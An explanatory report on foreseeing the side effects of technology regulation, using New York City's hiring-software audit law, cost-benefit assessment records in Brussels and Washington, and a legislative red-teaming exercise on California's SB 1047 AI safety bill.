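# Anticipating the unintended consequences of technology rules before they take effect

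## What is an unintended consequence of a rule, and when could it have been foreseen?

An unintended consequence of a rule is an effect that its makers neither aimed at nor knowingly accepted as a drawback. Some are welcome, but the ones that attract attention usually defeat the rule's purpose or do harm in an area its makers were not considering. Governments and researchers search for such effects in several ways, together called ex-ante assessment, which means any study of a rule's likely effects made before it takes effect. Ex-post evaluation is done afterwards. Judging whether ex-ante assessment works requires establishing what somebody knew, or could have known, when the rule was made.

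### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is a small but unusually well-documented rule on automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that software will assess them, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

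The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It requires the results to be published and relies on job seekers, employers and other regulators to react.

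The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

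These low counts do not show that most employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge this for themselves, and the law can apply to one of two firms with identical software and not the other. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is not covered by it, or uses no such software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

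The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer can lose less money by withholding a bad audit than by publishing it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost much more, and a bad published audit would be evidence in it. Wright and colleagues say that their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, the law gave employers with the worst results the strongest reason to withhold them.

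In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had received two complaints, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that advises employers on the audits the law requires, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 in the same set. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison covers the quality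 of audits but not employers that published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full but declined to research why so few people complained.

### Why purposeful action misfires

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the general problem its classic treatment in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five sources of trouble:

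- *Ignorance.* People act without the knowledge they would need, often sensibly, because gathering it takes time they do not have.
- *Error.* They misjudge the situation, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- *Immediate interest.* They want the first result so badly that they do not look at the later ones.
- *Basic values.* They feel bound to act whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift built up the wealth that then eroded its asceticism.
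- *Self-defeating prediction.* A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Marx's prediction of growing misery, Merton suggested, helped spur the labour organising that slowed it.

Ignorance and immediate interest both fit the New York case. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the law had passed in the final month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, when the term "bias audit" was undefined. She also said that her agency had neither expertise in artificial intelligence nor new money to acquire it.

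David Collingridge described a further difficulty with technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore preferred decisions that are easy to correct later. In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, Gervais (2010) goes further and argues that regulators should hold back, because unfinished technologies evolve in ways nobody can predict, and the less mature they are, the greater the risk that regulation will fail.

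Local Law 144 fits neither account very well. Its trouble came from employers deciding for themselves whether the law covered them, a hotline that misdirected callers, and an agency without specialists, rather than from changes in hiring software. All of these problems could have hindered a law on a mature technology. Collingridge's dilemma limits what anyone can know about a technology's future, but it is much less of a limit on predicting how firms and agencies will respond to rules, because there is a long record of how they have responded before.

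### The main mechanisms

Most side effects of technology rules come about in one of a few ways.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance at a threshold | Firms redesign a product to fall just outside the number that triggers the rule | Chip makers build processors that sit just under US export limits |
| Compliance in form only | Firms meet the wording of a duty without producing its intended result | Websites show cookie banners that visitors dismiss unread |
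| Substitution | People switch to something the rule does not cover | An employer stops using hiring software for New York jobs and turns to human screeners, whose bias nobody has to audit |
| Advantage to large firms | A fixed cost of compliance weighs least on the biggest | A yearly audit can cost a firm with ten vacancies as much as a firm with a thousand |
| Over-caution | Firms do more than the rule asks, or give up something lawful | An employer posts a bias audit with a long disclaimer that the law does not cover its tool |
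| Counter-moves by rivals | A competitor or foreign state retaliates or builds its own supply | A country cut off from advanced chips restricts exports of the minerals that go into them |
| Rushing before the effective date | People do as much as they can of what the rule will soon forbid | German shoppers stockpiled incandescent bulbs before the EU's phase-out began in 2009 |

The mechanisms overlap. New York's withheld audits look like avoidance at a threshold, but the threshold, 0.8, is not in Local Law 144. Employers took it from federal practice, so anyone looking for avoidance only in the text of the bill would have missed it.

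### Unintended, accepted or merely unwelcome

An unintended consequence can be foreseen. Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. Andrews counts the drowsiness as unintended even though the doctor expects it. For judging rules, it makes more sense to call it an accepted drawback, because better foresight would not have changed the prescription. The auditors' fees under Local Law 144 are also an accepted drawback.

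Other effects seem unintended only to a rule's opponents. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Discouraging the use of such tools was one way the law could work, and some campaigners had wanted a complete moratorium, though a software vendor might well call the company's decision an unintended loss.

Rule makers are tempted to do the opposite and claim afterwards that they intended the result. Merton compared this to a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was simply dismounting. Relying on documents from before the rule's adoption, such as statements of purpose, hearing records and rejected amendments, guards against both habits. Even these can leave doubt. New York's Council received warnings about weak enforcement and passed the law anyway, which could mean that members accepted the risk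 or that they thought the warnings were wrong.

### Three grades of foreseeability

An effect was *foreseen* if someone predicted it on the record before the rule was adopted. It was *foreseeable* if nobody did, but someone could have predicted it using evidence and a method available at the time. Otherwise, it was *unforeseeable*.

Critics foresaw the weak enforcement of Local Law 144. In November 2020, a year before adoption, twelve civil rights, labour and civil society groups wrote to the bill's sponsor that even the best such law would be "little more than a dead letter" unless individuals could sue under it (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *RE: Int. 1894-2020*, 2020). In April 2021 a second coalition called the audit duty "vague and unenforceable" and doubted that relying on a city agency would deter anyone (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Letter to Council Member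 Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, 2021). The Council gave individuals no right to sue, and two complaints in two years is close to what the signatories expected. But expert opinion was not unanimous. Raghavan (2020), a Cornell researcher who had studied these tools extensively, testified that the bill was "a step in the right direction".

Firms could have been expected to withhold bad audits. Neither letter describes this, although the first includes a request for mandatory reporting of results to the city's human rights commission, which would have made withholding harder. But economists had worked out by 1994 that firms report on themselves only when they lose less by reporting than by staying silent. The penalties were in the bill and employment lawyers knew the four-fifths rule, so someone could have predicted the withholding in 2021 with an afternoon's work.

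Little in this case belongs to the third grade. The best candidate is a recent change at the department. Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani it has gained money, staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). No method available in 2021 would have predicted that. If enforcement now picks up, the "dead letter" forecast will look worse than it did in 2025, so any verdict on a warning should be dated.

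### Hindsight and false alarms

People easily overstate how foreseeable a consequence was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Participants who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than participants who were not told. They did so even when asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they were largely unaware of its influence. This hindsight bias also affects anyone who reads a rule after it has failed, when the clause that caused the failure seems obvious.

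A search of the archive that starts from a rule's failure will tend to find the warnings that predicted it and miss the ones that predicted something else. The count therefore has to include false alarms, meaning recorded warnings that did not come true. It should measure both the share of real effects that somebody predicted and the share of predictions that came true. Suppose a rule could have twenty side effects and four occur. A critic who warned of all twenty predicted all four, but only 20% of the warnings were right, and the list did not help legislators decide which clause to fix. An analyst who warned of five and got three right missed one real effect, but 60% of the warnings were right.

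The New York letters show how hard it can be to count which warnings were right. Those who signed in 2020 feared that employers could satisfy the law with a cursory internal audit, but the adopted law requires an independent auditor. Those who signed in 2021 objected that requiring an audit before sale would miss tools that companies build for themselves, but the final law made employers responsible for audits, including those of in-house tools. Neither fear came true, but it would be unfair to call them false alarms because the Council removed the cause. They look more like Merton's self-defeating predictions, whether or not the letters prompted the changes. A third warning, that low fines would become a cost of doing business, has hardly been tested because enforcement has been so rare.

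### Where a rule's effects are fixed

A rule's effects can change as it is amended, so a warning about one version may not apply to the next. The New York bill, as proposed in February 2020, required technology companies to audit their tools before selling them, the National Law Review reported. The amended bill moved that duty to employers, over whom the city has clearer authority, and also seems to have narrowed the audit. In February 2021 twenty organisations, in a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2021), read the draft as covering a wide range of protected groups, including people with disabilities. The text adopted by the New York City Council (2021) names only the race, ethnicity and sex categories of federal reporting forms for testing. Formal assessment often skips amendments. In the European Union, Allen notes in *Improving Regulation-Making*, officials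 assess the original proposal but not usually the later amendments, even those that add new obligations.

The Council set the penalties and named the enforcer at *adoption*. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) records that the bill passed under a message of necessity, a mayoral certificate that lets the Council vote without the usual wait after a text becomes final. *Official guidance* then settled who was covered. CIO Dive reported that the department proposed rules in September 2022, revised them that December, and changed them again after comments at a second hearing in January. These rules contain the test that lets employers judge their own coverage. They also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removed a fifth of the impact ratios from the published reports. The department's powers of *enforcement* are disputed. Wright and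 colleagues read the law as giving it no authority to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller's auditors held that it could do so but rarely did.

The methods of ex-ante assessment are used at different points along this path. A regulatory impact assessment compares the expected costs and benefits of policy options, including doing nothing, usually at the proposal stage. In legislative red-teaming, people look for ways to evade, exploit or abuse a draft, and they can do this again after every amendment. Notice and comment is a US procedure that comes after the legislature has finished. An agency publishes a draft rule and answers the public's objections before the rule becomes binding. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product under supervision and under relaxed or specially applied rules, while a pilot tests the rule itself on a few firms or places. Forecasters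 can make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if the rule passes and if it does not. Modellers can simulate how firms, users and rivals would respond to one another once the rule is in force.

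## How does a regulatory impact assessment work, and how accurate has it been?

Regulatory impact assessment, which compares policy options by their costs and benefits, is the method governments use most. American agencies have done these assessments under presidential orders since 1981, and the European Commission has developed its own version since 2002 under the name Better Regulation. The result is usually a long document with a few headline figures, whose reliability depends on the steps used to produce them.

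### From the problem to the figures

An assessment begins by describing the problem and explaining why the state should deal with it. For example, buyers may be unable to see a defect, or a transaction may harm people outside it. The description determines whose behaviour the analysts will study. If they blame biased hiring software on careless employers, they may never ask what vendors and auditors will do.

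The next step is to set the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If that forecast is bad, the estimates built on it will be unreliable. In November 2000 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued an ergonomics rule aimed at injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Its analysts expected ten years of compliance to reduce these injuries from 647,344 to 517,344 a year. Congress repealed the rule in March 2001, before it had any effect, but by 2003 the count had dropped to 435,180 anyway, according to the White House budget office's yearly report to Congress on regulation (OMB 2005). OSHA had changed its instructions for recording injuries in the meantime, which may account for part of the drop. But if the rule had survived, anyone who simply compared 2000 with 2003 would have credited it with the whole drop.

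Analysts often have to guess at the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. For a 1993 rule on car airbags, OMB assumed that manufacturers would have provided half of the benefits anyway, at half of the cost, so it counted only the other half of each.

The analysts then list the options. Besides doing nothing, these might include an information campaign, a voluntary code, or a duty for large firms only. Officials who have already decided on one option can fill the rest of the list with options that nobody would choose.

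The analysts estimate the costs and benefits of each option. For the simplest costs, they multiply the hours a firm will spend by the hourly wage and the number of firms. Indirect costs, such as investment that firms put off, are harder to estimate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) of the research institute Resources for the Future, cites models of the whole economy in which the long-run cost of regulation to society exceeds direct spending on compliance by 30 to 50%. Analysts do not generally run such models for a single rule.

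Analysts usually measure benefits in natural units first, such as asthma attacks avoided, and then convert them into money to compare them with the costs, though this conversion is a choice. In an analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, published on January 12, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said that its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". The objection has some force, but when an analysis totals the costs in dollars and leaves out the health effects, a reader who looks only at the totals sees a rule that is nearly all cost.

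Analysts also have to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. To do this, they divide an amount due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. A benefit of €100 million in 20 years is worth €67 million today at a rate of 2%, €55 million at 3% and €26 million at 7%. The rate therefore matters a great deal when a rule's costs come early and its benefits come late, but very little when they come at the same time.

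Governments change the discount rate. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the American manual for regulatory impact assessments, set a default of 3%, with 7% as an alternative. A November 2023 revision lowered the default to 2%, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. The budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

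Since many of the inputs are guesses, a careful assessment gives ranges. When EPA tightened its air-quality standards in 1997, it expected benefits of $20 billion to $120 billion a year and costs of $10 billion to $22 billion. The ranges overlap slightly, so the agency could not rule out a net loss. Analysts can also calculate how wrong an input would have to be to change the conclusion, which economists call break-even analysis.

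Officials consult the public while preparing the assessment, and a separate office checks it. In Brussels, this is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the budget office, does the job in Washington and can send a draft rule back to the agency that wrote it.

### Brussels and Washington

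The two systems follow much the same steps at different points in the life of a rule.

| | European Commission | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly proposals for new laws, before Parliament and Council amend them | Regulations that agencies write under laws Congress has already passed |
| Trigger | Significant economic, social or environmental impacts are likely | An expected effect of $100 million a year or more calls for a full analysis |
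| Test | Officials compare options, but benefits need not exceed costs | Benefits must "justify" costs |
| Public comment | Normally 12 weeks, while officials prepare the proposal | On the published draft rule |
| Outside check | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | OIRA |

*Speed Over Substance* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, explains that the European Commission's guidelines cover impact assessment, consultation, scrutiny and later evaluation. The American cost-benefit test comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes how agencies later came to put money values on both costs and benefits. The order does not bind Congress, so a statute may give an agency a badly drafted duty that nobody has assessed and that the agency has little freedom to fix.

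Both systems have changed a good deal since the start of 2025. In February of that year, President Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies (Federal Register, 2025). These include the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which write many of the federal rules on technology, so OIRA can now warn about problems in more of those rules. Only the Federal Reserve's monetary functions are exempt, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

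Other American changes favour speed, at least for repeals. Agencies must now eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one. The tally records costs and cost savings, discounted at 7%. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives the example of an ongoing cost of $200 million first imposed in 2025, which counts as $187 million in 2024 terms. Executive Order 12866 had allowed OIRA 90 days for a review, with one possible extension of 30. JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* explains that a memorandum of October 2025 cut this to 28 days for deregulatory actions, or 14 where the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face. In those cases the memorandum also suggests that a cost-benefit analysis might not be worth doing, according to *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), a compendium on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Susan Dudley, a former head of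 OIRA, expressed concern that the shorter deadlines would reduce "analytical rigor". Repeals have side effects too. For example, firms that have already paid to comply may be undercut by rivals that never did, and a 14-day review leaves little time to look for such effects.

The European Commission announced its own reform on April 28, 2026, in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. It intends to assess more proposals, many of them more lightly. Major new laws and revisions will still receive a formal opinion from the board, which can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. "Targeted initiatives", which are meant to make a law work better while leaving its objectives largely unchanged, will receive only recommendations. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Alberto Alemanno objects that the Commission itself decides which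 label a proposal gets, and could present a substantial change as a mere improvement.

Under the same reform, analysts must draw up a "matrix of key impacts" at the outset and concentrate on those impacts. Shorter assessments may well find more readers, but a list made so early has to be based on what officials already expect, and no one will be responsible for studying the effects they leave out. *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, reports the Commission's reply that the matrix will not focus only on costs, and criticizes the Commission for not explaining how the matrix would work in practice.

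### A reporting duty on 10,000 firms

A hypothetical example shows where the calculation can miss side effects. A government wants to require a yearly safety report from every firm whose online product has more than 50,000 users, and 10,000 firms qualify. Each report takes 40 hours at €50 an hour, or €2,000, and each firm also spends €1,000 once to set up its records. The analysts expect each report to prevent €3,000 of harm. Over ten years, at the 3% discount rate recommended in the Commission's toolbox, the estimated net benefit is about €75 million.

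That calculation assumes that all 10,000 firms remain subject to the rule. Suppose instead that 600 withdraw their product. A firm that earns less than €2,000 a year from a product has good reason to withdraw it, although its users may value it far more than the firm does. Suppose also that each withdrawal costs users and owners a combined €15,000 a year, after accounting for the substitutes users find, and that these substitutes are just as risky but fall outside the rule. Another 900 firms split their product between two companies, each with fewer than 50,000 users. This costs each firm €6,000 at the start and €1,000 a year afterwards, which is cheaper than ten years of reports.

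| | All firms report | Some withdraw or split |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that report | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| Benefit per year | €30 million | €25.5 million |
| Cost of reports per year | €20 million | €17 million |
| Loss from withdrawn products per year | none | €9 million |
| Cost of running split firms per year | none | €0.9 million |
| One-off costs | €10 million | €13.9 million |
| Net result over ten years | +€75 million | −€26 million |

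The cost per report is €2,000 in both columns, so more careful research into it would not have helped. The analysts need to let the number of firms that report, in the first line, change, and to add lines for lost products and avoidance. The total cost of reports, which is the figure a minister is most likely to ask about, falls when fewer firms report, so a conventional estimate makes a rule look cheaper if firms escape it.

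The discount rate hardly matters here. At 7% the two results are +€60 million and −€24 million. A break-even calculation is much more useful. It shows that about 560 withdrawals, or 5.6% of the firms, would wipe out the whole gain even if no firm split. Analysts could then look for evidence on whether 5.6% is plausible, for example by asking small firms what their products earn or checking whether firms bunched just under the threshold in an earlier rule. Because these checks were possible, the withdrawals were foreseeable in the sense used above, even if nobody foresaw them.

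### How predictions compared with results

The best-known comparison of predicted with actual costs is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), which covers 28 environmental and workplace safety rules for which someone had later worked out the actual direct costs. The official prediction of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The 1999 working paper covered 25 rules and counted 12 overestimates and six underestimates. Both versions found more overestimates than underestimates, but the number of underestimates halved, so the counts must depend a good deal on which rules are included and how the authors judge close cases.

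For EPA and OSHA rules, analysts overestimated the cost of each unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, about as often as they underestimated it. They were worse at predicting how much a rule would achieve. They misjudged the baseline, or some firms did not comply, so the rule removed less pollution than expected, at a lower total cost. The predicted benefits were therefore probably too high as well. The analysts in the invented example made the same kind of error, since they knew the cost of a report but got the number of reports wrong.

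Rules that rely on economic incentives are an exception, because predictions of their unit costs were consistently too high. The standard example is the American system of tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, introduced in 1990. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the beginning of 1999 a permit for a ton sold for about $150. New technology helped bring costs down, and the trade in permits rewarded firms for finding it.

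Public comment may add to the bias toward overestimating costs, because firms have reason to complain about official estimates below their real costs but can keep quiet about estimates above them. Harrington and colleagues list this among their explanations, along with changes to a rule after the analysts had finished and the practice, under some environmental laws, of estimating the highest possible cost instead of the most likely one.

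In its 2005 review, the budget office (OMB) compared agencies' predicted ratios of benefits to costs with later findings for 47 rules that had usable follow-up studies. It counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 25% of the later figure. Agencies' predictions were accurate for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14. OMB described an estimate made in advance as "no more than an informed guess".

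The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, said that the draft of the review gave a misleading picture of the research and passed over considerable evidence that agencies overestimate costs. The economists Hahn, Litan and Malik cautioned that studies made after a rule takes effect have shortcomings of their own. One is that they also need a baseline. Nobody can observe what a firm would have spent without the rule, so the "actual" cost is partly an estimate.

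Researchers at Resources for the Future later examined benefits in more detail, in 34 retrospective reviews of environmental rules. *Presume Much*, a 2016 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises the results. Of 22 rules or requirements with figures for benefits, the predictions were at least 25% too high for ten, relatively accurate for six and too low for six. The article concludes from this that regulators "generally bungle their estimates". That is harsh, given that six predictions were about right and the errors went in both directions, but the tendency to overestimate benefits matches the budget office's result.

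All these samples are small, and none is random. OMB counted 113,798 final federal rules from 1981 until its 2005 report. It had reviewed 190 major ones with expected costs or benefits of more than $100 million a year outside the federal government, and as far as it knew, nobody had checked most of these against results. No general law required agencies to do so. Harrington and colleagues add that agencies have little incentive to check, because it takes staff time and may embarrass them. Their sample and the later one from Resources for the Future consist of environmental and workplace rules, where firms buy equipment with a known price. It is unclear whether analysts would do as well with rules on software or data.

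A larger gap, for anticipating side effects, is that none of these studies measures how many of a rule's side effects the analysts had listed, or how many of the listed ones came true. Suppose researchers went back to the invented reporting duty after a few years and found that firms had spent €17 million a year on reports, compared with the €20 million predicted. The estimate would be accurate by the budget office's standard. The comparison would leave out the 600 withdrawn products, because the assessment had no figure for them. The studies therefore give some reason to trust an official estimate of what a duty costs each firm, less reason to trust the estimate of how many firms will comply, and almost no information about how well analysts foresee side effects.

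### Amendments, guidance and urgent proposals

Even a perfect assessment covers only the version of the text that the analysts examined. EU legislators promised in 2016 to assess their own substantial amendments whenever they considered it "appropriate and necessary". The European Parliament used to do so occasionally but has stopped. According to the European Commission, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, has never assessed an amendment of its own, although it reports every year on how it uses the Commission's assessments. Some of these amendments are large, such as the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were added after the Commission's 2021 assessment.

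The Commission now proposes that all three institutions agree on what makes an amendment substantial, such as extending a duty to very small firms, and that whoever proposes a substantial amendment estimate its cost by a simple common method. For paperwork, this would be the "standard cost model", which multiplies the time and wages a task requires by the number of firms and how often they must do it. EEB fears that such simple calculations would ignore wider costs to society and the cost of doing nothing. The calculations would also cover only the left-hand column of the table above. If an amendment lowered a threshold from 50,000 users to 10,000, they would estimate the cost of the extra reports but not how many small firms would give up.

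Decisions made after a rule is adopted can make its assessment wrong in the same way. Fraas and Lutter, in a 1996 study that Harrington and colleagues describe, looked at five EPA rules on waste. For three of them, the agency had left batteries, fluorescent lamps and similar items out of its cost estimate because it was unsure whether the rules would apply to them and had no data. Officials later decided that the rules did apply. A further rule then exempted these items, saving an estimated $200 million, which gives an idea of what the original estimates had missed. Since the analysts knew about the uncertainty at the time, they could have published two totals, one for each reading of the rule, to show readers how much money depended on the answer.

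Governments sometimes skip the assessment when they are in a hurry. Several American export controls on chips took effect before the public could comment on them. The European Commission can exempt urgent proposals from its own rules, and three complaints about such exemptions led to the most thorough inquiry so far into how it uses that power.

The first of the three cases concerned a February 2025 proposal to reduce companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses. The second concerned two proposals against migrant smuggling, and the third a loosening of environmental conditions for farmers during the 2024 protests. All went ahead without an impact assessment or a public consultation. None concerned a technology law, but the same Better Regulation rules govern the Commission's technology proposals, so the weaknesses the inquiry found could affect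 those too.

The complainants in the supply-chain case objected that the Commission had relied partly on the assessment of the original law, which had supported broad duties. They argued that if circumstances had changed so much that the law needed rewriting before it applied, an assessment made under the old circumstances could hardly justify the new text. The same argument applies to any hasty amendment. The Commission replied that its Better Regulation rules are not binding law and expressly allow exceptions, and that it had collected the relevant evidence by other means.

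In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (November 25, 2025), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The rules allow exceptions for urgency without defining it, and the Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that almost any political priority could qualify. It had kept poor records of who granted the exceptions and why. In the supply-chain case, its departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. For the farm proposal, the document meant to replace an assessment came out more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the law had passed.

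In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and explain future exceptions and to reflect on "more transparent parameters" for urgency, but maintained that all three cases had been urgent. Its April reform then listed the grounds it would consider, including shocks, legal deadlines and "political context creating a need for urgent action". In June the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases. Anjinho found the reply constructive overall but called the reference to political context too vague, and said that urgent law-making could still become the norm. She also noted that the promise to keep records seemed to cover requests for exceptions from the Commission's departments, whereas the requests in these cases had come from its leadership. Alemanno points out that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board may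 comment on the evidence for an urgent proposal but has no say on whether the proposal was urgent.

The Commission has kept its three-month deadline for publishing the substitute document. The farm law went from proposal to adoption in 59 days, so even a document published on time could have come too late for the legislators. However, Anjinho judged only the procedure, so her findings do not establish that any of the laws had side effects that a full assessment would have caught.

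### Does assessment itself do harm?

Some lawyers think that requiring more assessment has unintended consequences of its own. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the American law professor Thomas McGarity argued that courts, presidents and Congress had imposed so many analytical demands on agencies that rulemaking had become rigid and slow. An agency that must defend every assumption against hostile experts will write fewer rules and hesitate to reopen old ones, even when the technology has changed. Companies that would rather have no rule benefit from the delay, and they can afford to hire the experts. The agency will also be tempted to make policy through informal guidance, which escapes most of these demands, so if McGarity was right, stricter assessment requirements cause some decisions to be assessed less.

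Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim about delay in two studies. The first, published in 2010, used records of rules that federal agencies proposed between 1983 and 2006. It found that procedural requirements did not seem to interfere much with agencies' ability to act, or in most cases to act on time. The second, published in 2012, covered the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, when courts and presidents greatly increased their demands. The evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

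This is good evidence against the idea that American rulemaking as a whole had stalled. It is weaker evidence against McGarity's more specific worry, because the records omit rules that agencies gave up before proposing, and a count of rules gives a minor correction the same weight as a major safety standard. A few important rules could have been badly hindered without much effect on the averages.

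The same two researchers are closer to McGarity's view on the influence of industry. In 2006 they examined more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 public comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final text while others did not. European consultations also attract many businesses. When the Commission asked for views on its Better Regulation reform, 122 of the 288 submissions came from companies and business associations, and four from consumer organisations.

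Dropping the assessment does not remove this advantage. Anjinho found that the Commission had failed to seek balanced views in both the supply-chain and the farm case. According to the complainants, the Commission had invited few civil society groups to its supply-chain meetings compared with businesses, and had consulted only the farming sector on the farm proposal.

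## How is a draft law red-teamed, and what does that find?

Legislative red-teaming starts with the firms that would try to avoid a rule, for example by splitting a product in two so that they don't have to write a report. An impact assessment can miss these firms even if it estimates the cost of the report correctly. The name comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team attacks its own side's plans or systems to find weak points before an enemy does.

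The team lists everyone who will have to obey, enforce or use the rule, and writes down what each of them wants. Someone then takes on each role, reads the draft in the way that best serves that role, and lists the steps they would take. If the draft allows something its drafters did not want, they fix it. The team then tests the revised version the same way, since people can exploit a new exception or definition too.

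The table shows the first steps in red-teaming SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan. The moves are invented examples.

| Actor | Motive | Possible move |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm | Avoid cost and delay | Train a model just below the size that triggers the duty, or write a plan too vague to breach |
| Rival firm | Slow a competitor | Complain about the competitor's plan shortly before a product launch |
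| Enforcer | Win prominent cases | Stretch a broad term to reach the richest defendant |
| Auditor | Keep the client | Check that the documents exist, without testing the safeguards |
| Whistleblower | Protection or revenge | Report a trivial lapse to make dismissal harder |
| Foreign state | Catch up | Study published safety plans for gaps in the models' defences |

### Two hostile readings of SB 1047

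The bill applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", put their safeguards in a written protocol, and file statements that they were complying. One kind of critical harm involved damage of at least $500 million. The definition ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

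In 2024, as the bill neared its final votes, Neil Chilson published *Red Teaming AI Legislation*. Chilson is a computer scientist and lawyer who had held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he studied dozens of cases under its broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. In the paper, he played the role of two officials.

The first is an ambitious prosecutor in 2030. A security company's faulty update has stopped millions of California computers from starting, costing $400 million, and a woman has suffered kidney damage because her dialysis machine failed. A subcontractor had checked the update with a tool built partly on a large AI model. The prosecutor goes after the model's developer, because the bill fits the security company badly and the subcontractor has little money.

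The prosecutor first searches the developer's filings for a missed step. If there is none, the prosecutor has to argue that the harm was serious enough and that the developer took too little care. The damage is $400 million and the limit is $500 million, so the prosecutor argues that the harm is "of comparable severity." The prosecutor also cites the outage itself as the best evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

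A court might well reject the first argument. The legislature set a minimum for financial damage, which would mean little if a catch-all covered losses 20% smaller. But Chilson expects no court would decide the point. Companies settle the overwhelming majority of the FTC's cases of this type, often because a trial costs too much even for a defendant that expects to win.

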